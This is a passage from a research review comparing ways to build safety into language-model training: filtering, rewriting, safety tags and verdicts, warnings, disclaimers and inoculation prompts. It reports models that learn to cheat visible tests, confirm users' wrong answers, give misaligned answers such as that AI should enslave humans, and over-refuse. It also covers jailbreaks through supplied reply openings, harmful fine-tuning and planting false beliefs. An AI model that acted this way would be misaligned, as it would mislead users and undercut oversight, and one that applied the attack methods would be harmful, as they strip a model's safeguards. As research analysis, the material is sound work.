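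An earlier switch also gives a model more of the new text, since switching at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens for the mixture, compared with 240 billion at 60%. But the model that had the lessons from the start did not do best everywhere, so the benefits in the earlier study are less likely to have come simply from the amount of synthetic text. The model that never switched did poorly, which also supports the earlier result on strict filtering, although the two studies share many researchers and much of their data.

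### General ability and needless refusals

Maini and colleagues report in the published summary that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% without any loss of performance on general tasks. Their scores for the models without tags mostly support the claim about general tasks.

| Pretraining text | Average of nine tests | School mathematics | Trivia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
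| Only text that scored 0 | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Plus refusals and moral education | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The averages are almost the same, but the table omits the tagged model, which reached 8.4%. The scores also barely support one of the main reasons for rewriting, which was to save facts that a filter would delete. Strict filtering hardly affected the trivia score, and adding the rewrites lowered it by another 1.6 points. An 8-billion-parameter model that rewrites a dated caption as a vague conversation about the past could cause this drop, though the difference is small.

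The follow-up study found the opposite on trivia. The model that had the lessons from the start answered 12.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. Its average over seven tests was also slightly higher, at 37.2% against 36.1%. The trivia scores are much lower than in the first study, probably because the two teams ran the test differently, so only comparisons within each study are informative. Together, the studies suggest that the lessons do not harm general ability much, but the evidence does not settle whether rewriting preserves facts.

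Maini and colleagues tested for needless refusals with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and found that safety pretraining did not appear to increase them. Yet in the paper's introduction they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness" from such refusals. The follow-up may explain the discrepancy. On ordinary requests, models that had the lessons early refused slightly less under ordinary sampling but slightly more with SafeBeam. When these models did answer with SafeBeam, their answers were more often helpful.

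### Rewriting without an explanation

Other developers use rewriting only to clean up text. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to remove private information and abuse from documents while keeping everything else. They estimate that the rewriting takes at most about a third as much compute as training on the same data, and less with a smaller model.

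One of their experiments directly compares deletion with rewriting, although it concerns privacy and not norms. They invented 10,000 companies and wrote a description of each, treating the current chief executive's name as public and the incoming one's as private. They then fine-tuned small models on three versions of the descriptions. The model trained on the raw text correctly answered 32% of questions about public facts and 26% of those about private ones. A commercial service for removing personal information deleted both kinds of name, and the model trained on its output answered no questions of either kind correctly. The model trained on the rewritten text correctly answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones.

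They also rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board. The average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the score for conversations that Gemini had made up. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages scored 92% on a quiz about facts in the originals. The rewritten messages were far more varied than the made-up conversations, because each one started from something a person had written.

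Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests or recognised abuse. But a developer could use their method to make a comparison that Maini and colleagues did not, by rewriting the same harmful pages once as clean text and once as clean text with an explanation of the harm. The two versions would cover the same subjects in similar prose, so a difference in behaviour between models trained on them would be much stronger evidence that the explanations matter.

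### Rewriting the whole corpus

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the whole pretraining corpus, not just the harmful text, as the experience of a single narrator. They argue that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate many authors with conflicting values, and that post-training changes this only superficially. In the rewritten corpus, the text of *Moby-Dick* would begin with the narrator sitting down to read it. A biography of a scientist who faked data would include the narrator's thoughts on how one lie led to others and damaged public trust. Other texts would become conversations with teachers, friends or a grandfather.

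Aydin and colleagues expect such a model to find it harder to use its knowledge against its values, because it would have learned both from the same sentences. They also want training to progress from simple ideas to difficult ones, for example from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in medicine and law. Existing language models would do the rewriting and pass on their own values. The authors accept that today's models are easy to manipulate, but point out that nobody would be trying to manipulate a model that rewrites text in private.

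This addresses the worry about attackers but not the one about ordinary mistakes. If the rewriting model tended to write vaguely, or to present one side of a disputed question, it would do so across the corpus, and the new model would have few other texts to learn from. Developers would also have to decide which lesson to draw from a text like Harlan's dissent in Plessy, where even people who reach the same verdict give different reasons. Aydin and colleagues also acknowledge that some customers may not want a model with fixed values.

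Aydin and colleagues ran no experiments. Other evidence supports parts of their plan, since safety behavior learned from explanations and refusals in pretraining survived harmless fine-tuning better than behavior learned only in post-training. It gives less support to their demand that training convey values from the first token. In the follow-up by Maini's team, the model that held up best after the mathematics training, under ordinary sampling, had spent its first 120 billion tokens on safe text with none of the lessons.

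## Marking text with safety labels during pretraining

Rewriting harmful pages takes a capable model and loses some of their content. Labeling takes less compute, because a small classifier can do it, and leaves the text unchanged. The label's position determines what the model learns from it. If "good" or "bad" comes before each passage, the model learns to write either kind on request, and a developer can ask for the good kind. If the label comes after each passage, the model learns to judge what it has just read or written.

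### Asking for the good kind

Conditional training puts the label first. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared it with filtering and three other methods. Their software split documents into sentences, or into lines for computer code, and scored each one. It put a "good" tag before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag before nearly all the rest. The model trained on everything with the ordinary loss, so it learned the probability

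p(sentence | tag, earlier text)

When the team later used the model, they started it with the "good" tag and blocked it from writing the "bad" one.

Suppose a security checker tags 40% of the database functions in a corpus "good" and 60% "bad". It makes some mistakes, so 5% of the "good" functions and 95% of the "bad" ones are faulty. The overall share of faulty functions is then

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.59

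A model trained to imitate this corpus without the tags writes a faulty function 59% of the time. A model trained with the tags writes one 5% of the time after the "good" tag, but still 59% of the time if it generates the tags itself at the same rates as in the corpus.

The target would also be 5% if a filter deleted every "bad" function. In principle, filtering and conditional training teach the same behaviour, and both repeat the checker's mistakes. But the model trained on tagged data also learns to predict the bad functions, which may improve its general skill but also gives users a way to make it write them.

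Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Their three separate goals were less toxic text, less personal information, and Python code that follows the language's official style guide. In the toxicity experiment, the average toxicity score of the model's writing fell by about 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. The model trained with tags did about as well as the ordinary one on general language tests.

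Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three experiments, and it beat the tags on code style. In the experiments on personal information and code, it left the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The team used GPT-3, a much larger model, as a standard of general ability. But on a test of writing working programs, the filtered model matched or beat the tagged one.

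The filter also had two disadvantages that a developer could avoid. It deleted whole documents based on their average score, while the tags applied to single sentences. The team also kept the amount of training fixed, so the filtered model was trained on the remaining documents more than once. A developer with plenty of text could replace the deleted documents with new ones.

A more general weakness is that the same programs assigned the tags and scored the results. A model that had learned to write abuse that the toxicity classifier misses would have scored well.

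The team also had another language model write prompts designed to draw out the unwanted text and refine those prompts over ten rounds. Tagged and filtered models generally resisted the prompts best, but the prompts were still getting more effective after the tenth round. On toxicity, the most resistant model came from unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences, but that model did very badly on a test of understanding ordinary passages.

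Tags worked better when they were present from the start of training. In the experiment on personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth (lower is better). A forum post about the work, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, suggests an explanation called the "fresh start hypothesis", that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour, but says there is no strong evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that the model with tags throughout had seen more tagged text.

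In the discussion under the post, a reader asked what the model writes after the "bad" tag. The reply was that it tends to write toxic text, but not always, because the team had tagged only about the safest 5% of sentences "good". Most "bad" sentences were therefore harmless, and the "good" tag taught the model to imitate unusually clean text rather than to recognize which sentences are wrong. Someone in the discussion also suggested deleting the "bad" tag from the model before releasing it, so that anyone who wanted the toxic mode would have to rediscover it.

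### Labels in ordinary words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, put the label in plain English. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each sample for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% of the samples scored 0.5 or more. Before nine tenths of these they placed a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or an instruction to complete the text in a toxic manner. They placed the opposite kind of sentence before nine tenths of the samples that scored below 0.1, and left the others alone. In a second version, they wrote a number in place of the sentence: "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for clean ones. The two versions train the probabilities

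p(sample | instruction) and p(sample | toxicity score)

About 65% of the samples in the first version had no label, so the model also trained on p(sample) in the ordinary way.

Their filter was fairer than the one Korbak and colleagues used because it replaced each toxic sample with a new harmless one. They tested the models on about 100,000 sentence openings, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

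| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 35% |
| Filtering | 31% | 28% |
| Instructions, with none in the prompt | 34% | 30% |
| Instructions, with a non-toxic one in the prompt | 14% | 11% |

Labeling did much better than filtering when the prompt asked for harmless text, and slightly worse when it did not. As with the tagged database functions, most of the benefit depended on that request. The team also acknowledges that the toxic instruction would make the model produce toxic text.

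The comparison still gives the labelled model an advantage, because the filtered and ordinary models never received a request for harmless text. Such a request might have helped them too, as it helped the model trained on 4chan posts. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar effect with web addresses. Starting the text with Wikipedia's address made an ordinary model less toxic, and it reduced toxicity even more in a model trained with source addresses. A web address doesn't indicate whether a text is acceptable, so a label can reduce toxicity just by pointing the model to a cleaner part of the corpus.

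Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether their models could recognise offensive text, using a score on which random guessing gets 50. The smaller models scored between 50 and 57, so the differences between them mean little. Among the largest models, the ordinary model scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the model trained with instructions 61.7. Filtering did not damage recognition here as it had for Longpre and colleagues, perhaps because this filter removed and replaced only 4% of the text.

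The evidence for keeping bad text is stronger when the aim is general skill. Cui and colleagues tagged training data by quality, then trained some models on all of the tagged data and others on only the higher-quality part. The models that also saw the lower-quality text did better, and their lead grew with the amount of compute. But Cui and colleagues limit this conclusion to improving a model's performance, and cite Rathi and Radford's work as evidence that filtering can suppress unwanted abilities. Even if a model can learn a lot about chemistry from a badly written page, it may not learn to be polite from a page of insults.

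### A verdict after every passage

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues insert a safety label after each passage of training text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, first splits each document into sentences and joins neighbouring sentences into passages of up to about 100 words. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters then labels each passage "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". After an "Unsafe" label, the software also inserts an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there.

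The model trains on the passages as well as the verdicts. The new part of what it learns is

p(verdict | passage, earlier text)

Conditional training reverses the order of passage and label. Leaving out the earlier text, the two orders are related by a basic rule of probability:

p(label) × p(passage | label) = p(passage) × p(label | passage)

A model trained with the label first therefore has, in principle, enough information to work out whether a passage is bad. But it never practises doing so, and its next-token predictions do not directly give the answer. A model trained with the verdict last gives its judgment as the next few tokens. (The harmfulness tag that Maini and colleagues used did neither job cleanly, because it appeared at random positions.)

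Fine-tuning then uses the same format, with a verdict on the user's request at the start of the assistant's reply and another after each passage of the reply. The loss covers the reply and all the verdicts but not the request. In use, the model first generates a verdict on the request, then one on its own reply about every hundred words, and stops if it labels a passage unsafe.

Because the model also trains on the unsafe passages, the method relies on the model detecting unsafe text after it has started writing it. In the published examples, the model wrote between a few words and half a sentence of a harmful answer before stopping. That is early enough to interrupt a long set of instructions, but a short piece of text could be complete before the first safety label. The faulty database function, for example, has far fewer than 100 words. A classifier trained to detect violence and crime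 would probably also label the function safe, since it looks like ordinary code.

### An invented medical world

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn harmful behaviour from harmless text. This is hard to test with web pages, because nobody can list everything a corpus implies. They therefore invented a world called MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 imaginary drugs and 1,500 imaginary outcomes, some safe and some dangerous. They used a program to assign outcomes to drugs or pairs of drugs and turn these facts into sentences.

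The world's one rule about harm is that a text may not start from a dangerous outcome and name a drug that causes it, because that would help a poisoner. A text may still start from a drug and say that it leads to heart failure, or name a drug that produces a safe outcome, such as lower blood pressure.

The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text from this world. They compared five versions of the text; the table below shows four. Ordinary filtering deleted only the sentences that broke the rule. Heavier filtering deleted every mention of a dangerous outcome, including warnings about side effects. Rewriting replaced each forbidden sentence with one that described the outcome as dangerous. The labeled version added verdicts to the text left by ordinary filtering.

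After fine-tuning, every model refused direct requests for a way to cause harm. The team then tried two attacks. In the first, they supplied the opening of the reply and let the model continue. They tested two openings and reported the higher success rate. In the second, they fine-tuned the model further on harmless questions and answers from the same world.

| Pretraining text | Success with a supplied opening | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on permitted questions |
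|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 30.60% | 43.20% | 73.46% |
| Heavier filtering | Near zero | Near zero | 53.89% |
| Rewriting | 43.00% | 62.00% | Not stated in figures |
| Filtering plus labels | 7.60% | 2.20% | 75.00% |

The filtered model was never trained on a sentence that broke the rule, yet it could often name a drug that would cause a given harm. It had learned which drugs had dangerous effects and how to work backwards from safe outcomes to drugs, and combining the two was enough. This is good evidence that filtering out explicit instructions does not remove a capability if the model can infer them from the remaining facts.

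Heavier filtering did remove it, but the model then answered far fewer permitted questions correctly. Part of that loss was due to the test, which included questions about dangerous side effects. A model trained without any mention of those effects could hardly answer them. O'Brien and colleagues had an easier time removing dangerous biology, partly because few ordinary questions depend on it.

Rewriting did worse than filtering on both attacks, perhaps because the rewritten sentences still connected the drug with the harm. But the rewrites came from templates and were much simpler than the conversations and lessons that Maini and colleagues produced. The result shows that calling an outcome dangerous does not stop a model from learning how to cause it, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of explaining in detail why nobody should.

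The comparison shows that filtering with practice in judgment works better than filtering alone. It doesn't show whether harmful text is worth keeping, because the team added the labels after filtering had deleted every sentence that the world counts as harmful. To test that, the team would also have had to train a model on the unfiltered sentences with labels, which is not among the five versions.

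The team tested whether the verdicts had to appear in pretraining. With the more effective opening, a model that saw them only in fine-tuning gave forbidden answers 44.20% of the time, compared with 7.60% for the model that saw them in both stages. In a harder version of the world, where drugs cause an intermediate change in the body before the final outcome, the rates were 64.20% and 16.80%, respectively. In the simpler world, the filtered model, which saw no verdicts, gave forbidden answers 30.60% of the time, so verdicts in fine-tuning alone gave no protection against this attack in that world.

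### The method on real text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Maini and colleagues had also used. They then fine-tuned the models on a public instruction set that included safety examples. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests when the team added verdicts in one stage, both or neither. The last two columns show results from the same kind of string-search attack as in the 4chan experiment, run on two collections of requests.

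| Verdicts added in | Supplied opening | Search, first collection | Search, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
| Both stages | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |

After fine-tuning, labels in pretraining gave no protection by themselves, and on one collection the model pretrained with labels did much worse than the one without. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between ordinary fine-tuning data and the labelled corpus. A model fine-tuned on replies without verdicts presumably stops producing verdicts. The labels had helped before fine-tuning, when attacks that asked the models to continue harmful text succeeded 2.92% of the time with labels and 9.89% without.

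Most of the improvement came from adding verdicts in fine-tuning, which lowered the success rate for supplied openings by about 47 percentage points. Adding them in pretraining as well lowered it by another 10 points, which cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half. For a developer on a small budget, fine-tuning is the better place to add verdicts, since it requires labels on far less text.

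Pretraining with labels also made the models better at recognising harm. Li and colleagues tested this by showing the models a mix of harmful and harmless replies from a larger model and asking them to classify each one.

| Verdicts added in | Harmful replies caught (recall) | Flagged replies that were harmful (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.35% | 97.75% |
| Both stages | 91.22% | 94.89% |

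The model with labels in both stages missed about 9 in 100 harmful replies, compared with about 20 for the other model, but it raised slightly more false alarms. This is direct evidence that practice on a whole corpus teaches a model one part of a norm, which is how to recognise a violation. The team attributes the improvement to the much wider range of text in pretraining.

The classifier that wrote the labels caught 91.3% of the harmful replies in the same collection of tests, almost exactly the same share as the model trained on those labels. The model apparently learned to copy the classifier's judgment, and probably its mistakes as well. Some of those mistakes are serious. When the classifier judged requests instead of replies, it flagged 37% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

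The finished model did not seem to show this caution in ordinary use. It gave helpful answers to 96% of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.67% for the model without labels. These requests were not chosen to sound harmful, and an overcautious model is most likely to refuse requests that do. On six general tests, the labelled model averaged 46.77% and the unlabelled one 47.56%, so the labels reduced general ability only slightly.

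Li and colleagues also varied how often the verdicts appeared, using smaller models with 360 million parameters. Attacks with a supplied opening succeeded 21% of the time with passages of up to 100 words, 27% with up to 200, 39% with up to 300 and 33% with up to 1,000. The most frequent verdicts worked best, but the differences among the longer intervals follow no clear pattern.

Adding verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning gave the lowest attack success rates at every model size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But its advantage in recognising harm over adding verdicts only in fine-tuning was smaller for larger models, which may learn this skill from fewer examples. The team suggests labelling only the later part of the pretraining corpus for larger models, which would avoid much of the labelling work.

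None of these experiments with real text directly compared labels with filtering. Li and colleagues trained all their models on the same web pages, which other developers had already selected for quality and safety. The only filtered model they compared against was the one released by Maini and colleagues, which complied with 60.91% of harmful requests when given an opening. That model had trained on six times as much text, including rewrites and refusals, and was fine-tuned differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of labels.

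### When the developer loses control

The team assumed that attackers could use and fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service. The developer could therefore mix about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into whatever data a customer supplied. It could also start every reply with the marker that introduces a verdict, so the model had to begin by judging the request.

With both precautions, the labelled model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful replies. With only the first precaution, the unlabelled model and the model from Maini and colleagues each complied with more than 75% after fine-tuning on harmful replies.

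Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip both precautions. Without them, the labelled model complied with 20.75% of harmful requests after the mathematics training and 79.50% after training on harmful replies. The team removed the two precautions together, so these figures do not show which one had the greater effect. In a printed example of a successful attack, the model gave the harmful answer and no longer produced the verdicts that had protected it.

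The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted fine-tuning because they lacked the dangerous knowledge. A model trained on labeled text still has that knowledge, and an attacker only has to make the model stop judging itself. If a model's weights will be public, labels are a poor substitute for filtering out facts that almost nobody needs.

### Verdicts without reasons

Safety Reflection Pretraining teaches a model that a passage is unsafe and roughly which category it belongs to, but not why it is unsafe. The label "Unsafe: Violent" could follow a threat, a war memoir or a court's account of a lynching. A model might learn the difference from thousands of labels, but as with Plessy, the labels may fit more than one rule.

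Li and colleagues added a short hint to each verdict. A language model with 20 billion parameters read each pair of neighbouring passages and wrote about 15 words connecting them. The hints are instructions for what to write next and do not explain the verdict, as a critique would. In the paper's example, from an old argument about war with Native Americans, the classifier marks one passage as controversial because of "Unethical Acts". The hint that follows is an instruction to describe the conditions for theft and safe treaties, with references to burning houses and taking scalps. A critique might have explained that the passage treats a whole people as children or savages.

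The hints still made the model much harder to attack through its prompts. Attacks with a supplied opening succeeded 0.30% of the time, compared with 7.47% for verdicts alone, and the automated searches succeeded about 1% of the time. General ability did not decline. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics without any verdicts in the data, the model with hints complied with 33.50% of harmful requests, compared with 20.75% for the model without hints.

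The hints gave no reasons, so something else about them must have helped against the prompt attacks. They may have made the model plan each passage before writing it, or made the verdicts harder to skip. A model trained on critiques could get the same benefit from the extra text between passages, even if it learned nothing from the reasons. To show that the reasons helped, an experiment would need a second model trained on inserted comments of the same length that do not explain what is wrong.

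## Warnings placed around bad examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for developers to add more than a one-word label to each bad example, and they often add a warning. In the experiments that test this, models mostly learn the bad content anyway. Explicitly asking for the bad content in the training prompt works better, because the model then tends to show the behaviour less when nobody asks for it. But the protection is partial, and a prompt that resembles the training prompt can bring the behaviour back.

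### Vulnerable code under a warning

Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, on each of five datasets. The first presented vulnerable code as correct. The second presented it as code to avoid, under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". The third explained vulnerabilities in prose without showing code, and the fourth only mentioned them in passing, for instance in fiction about hackers. The fifth contained secure code and no references to vulnerabilities. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into each dataset, then asked the models for functions that are easy to get wrong, such as database queries and logins.

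| Training material | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code shown as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code under a warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained on warnings wrote vulnerable code more than four times as often as the untrained model and included a warning in every output. Enkhbayar concludes that the model learned what tends to follow a warning but not why the warning was there. The next-token loss rewards this if the warning is not masked.

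Because every output contained a warning, the study measured only how often the model writes vulnerable code alongside its own warning. Developers worry more about vulnerable code without a warning, and the study did not measure how often the model would produce it if something stopped the model from writing warnings. Nearly a quarter of the outputs had a warning but no vulnerable code, so the model had learned to write warnings more reliably than vulnerable code.

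The warnings appeared every time, which is odd. Enkhbayar describes the vulnerable code as a small fraction of the training data, so a model that imitated that mixture should write most functions without a warning. The test requests may have closely resembled the training requests that came with warnings. The paper does not report the proportions or which tokens counted toward the loss.

The prose dataset is the closest to rewriting, since it kept the subject and removed the code. Training on it led to vulnerable code less than half as often as training on the examples with warnings. The study did not test filtering alone, because every dataset that removed the vulnerable code also added something. The secure-code dataset is the closest to filtering, and training on it worked far better than training with the warnings.

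### What the percentages can support

Enkhbayar calls the rates for warned and unwarned code statistically indistinguishable because Fisher's exact test gave a p-value above 0.05, but does not state how many outputs the rates are based on. All six rates of vulnerable code fit a sample of 30 (25, 23, 10, 7, 5 and 3 vulnerable outputs), but the 12% of outputs with a warning in the prose condition does not, so the sample may have been larger. A sample of 150 would fit every figure in the table.

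With 30 outputs per model, the warning made a difference of two outputs. If warnings had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four (p ≈ 0.75). But a sample this small would also miss a fairly useful warning. If the model trained on unwarned code wrote 25 vulnerable outputs, the difference would be significant only if the other model wrote 17 or fewer, so a drop from 83% to 60% would not be significant.

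With 30 outputs per model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14. With 150, it runs from a reduction of about 16 points to an increase of about 2. The data are therefore compatible with the warning having no effect and with it helping moderately. To show that the two rates are practically equal, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and collect enough data to rule it out. Ruling out a difference of 10 points would take nearly 300 outputs per model at these rates.

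The model trained on warnings wrote vulnerable code in 23 of its 30 outputs, compared with 5 for the untrained model and 10 for the model trained on prose. Even with only 30 outputs per model, its differences from the other two are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the prose model and the untrained one could easily be due to chance, so the study does not establish that reading about vulnerabilities makes a model write them. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, and Enkhbayar does not mention repeating any.

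### The same features with and without a warning

To explain the result, Enkhbayar examined a different model, Gemma-2-2B, with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. One feature, associated with running code, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote safe code. A probe trained only on unwarned vulnerable code also recognised the warned outputs.

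Enkhbayar interprets this as the model failing to separate describing a vulnerability from introducing one. But both outputs contained vulnerable code, so any feature that responds to such code would be active in both. A good security reviewer also has to recognise the same fault in a textbook and in a working program. Comparing vulnerable code with a prose discussion of the same vulnerability would have better tested whether the model confuses the two.

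Enkhbayar also tried to correct the behaviour afterwards. Telling the model to write secure code or act as a security expert had no effect, but telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the rate of vulnerable code to 0%. Enkhbayar considers this impractical, since a developer would already have to know about the problem and the model might refuse too many requests. The result still suggests that the model could write safe code when a prompt cast doubt on its training.

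### Documents that open with a disclaimer

A larger model can also learn from text it can recognise as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to plant false beliefs in language models. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to what they called egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Another claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The team mixed these documents with an equal number of web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on them.

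The team then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All of them weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the documents as false, so recognising a warning evidently did not stop them from learning what came after it.

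The longer disclaimer resembles a critique because it says what is wrong. But it came before a document of about 500 tokens that supported the false claim throughout, so the result is weak evidence about critiques that explain an error at length or give the correct answer afterwards.

Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned models on conversations instead of documents, counting both sides of the conversation toward the loss. A disclaimer in either the user's message or the assistant's reply still failed to prevent belief in the plausible claims. But when they trained a model with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true, and then tested it without the prompt, the model did not believe even the plausible claims. The same kind of instruction at the top of documents weakened belief but did not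 fully prevent it.

The team suggests that pretending gives the model a separate role, and that training changes this role rather than the model's ordinary answers. They did not examine the model's internals to test this. Alternatively, the model may have had less to learn because the system prompt already contained the facts, so it could predict the replies from the prompt. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false facts but did not help.

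Context can also affect when a model brings up a claim without affecting whether the model believes it. In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag before each document and masked the tag from the loss. Models trained this way mentioned the false claim much less often in unrelated conversations, but still believed it when asked. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put the fact itself in a masked prompt before each document. The resulting belief was weaker, and the models abandoned it when someone argued against it. However, that study used 200 to 500 documents per fact and compared the result with models trained on 10,000, which may explain some of the difference.

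### Insecure code for teaching

A request in the user's message made more difference in an experiment with insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. As expected, the model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The team calls this emergent misalignment.

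In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. The model trained on this version did not show similar misbehaviour. The researchers infer that the assistant's apparent intention matters as well as the code, since a malicious assistant would give someone insecure code without telling them, whereas giving it to a teacher who asks for it is ordinary help.

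Enkhbayar counted vulnerable code, whereas Betley and colleagues counted harmful answers on other subjects, so their seemingly opposite results are not directly comparable. *Inoculation Prompting*, a later study by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, tested the teaching models on code as well and reports that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching requests. The context had kept the insecure code from affecting the models' general conduct, but had not taught them to avoid writing it.

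Some of the general misconduct also remained. When Tan and colleagues added a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none under the same prompt.

The control has also given less clear results in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models in which the teaching version caused significantly more misalignment than no fine-tuning, though less than the ordinary insecure code. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment rates did not consistently differ between the two versions. The paper also cites a replication attempt that consistently found emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Experiments on models that hardly become misaligned cannot show much about whether context prevents misalignment.

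Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure examples caused emergent misalignment only when they made up at least 75% of the fine-tuning data. A few condemned examples in a large, mostly good dataset may therefore carry little risk of emergent misalignment, even if they still teach the model the specific fault.

Framing can also make harmless-looking text harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of presenting seven false facts, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false". Only the instructed-false version misaligned the model. Two classifiers that read the training text rated nearly all of both versions as harmless, so a content filter would have let the damaging version through. The paper proposes that this happened because training a model to contradict its own beliefs can misalign it.

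### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two teams used the effect of a request to develop a training method they call inoculation prompting. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leave the replies unchanged, and omit the request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues tested the technique on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that cheat by returning the expected answer to a visible test. For example, a function that should add two numbers might always return 5 because the visible test adds 2 and 3. They inoculated the training prompts by requesting code that passes only the visible test.

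All four inoculation prompts reduced cheating compared with ordinary training on the same solutions. With two of them, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the programming language C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use does not explain the result on its own.

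In another experiment, the training data taught a model to praise users and confirm their answers to arithmetic problems. The users' answers were always right in training, and the experiment tested whether the model would also confirm wrong ones. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it confirm wrong answers less often, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. The method also made a sentiment classifier rely less on a misleading pattern and made replies to forum posts less hostile.

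Wichers and colleagues found that prompts usually work better if they bring out the behaviour more strongly before training. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four of the cases they tested. This way of choosing a prompt failed in a fifth case because the untrained model ignored the instructions.

The next-token loss may explain this. Each training step raises the model's score for the next token in the training text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If a model gives the first token of a cheating solution a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request to cheat, the increase is nine times as large after the ordinary request. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that, because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

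In one harmless example, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers to school mathematics problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to respond in Spanish and the test prompt asked it to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although it had seen no such answers in fine-tuning. A model trained without the Spanish instruction did so 2% of the time. The result depended heavily on the test prompt. Under a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, the model trained with the instruction answered in capitalised English only 35% of the time.

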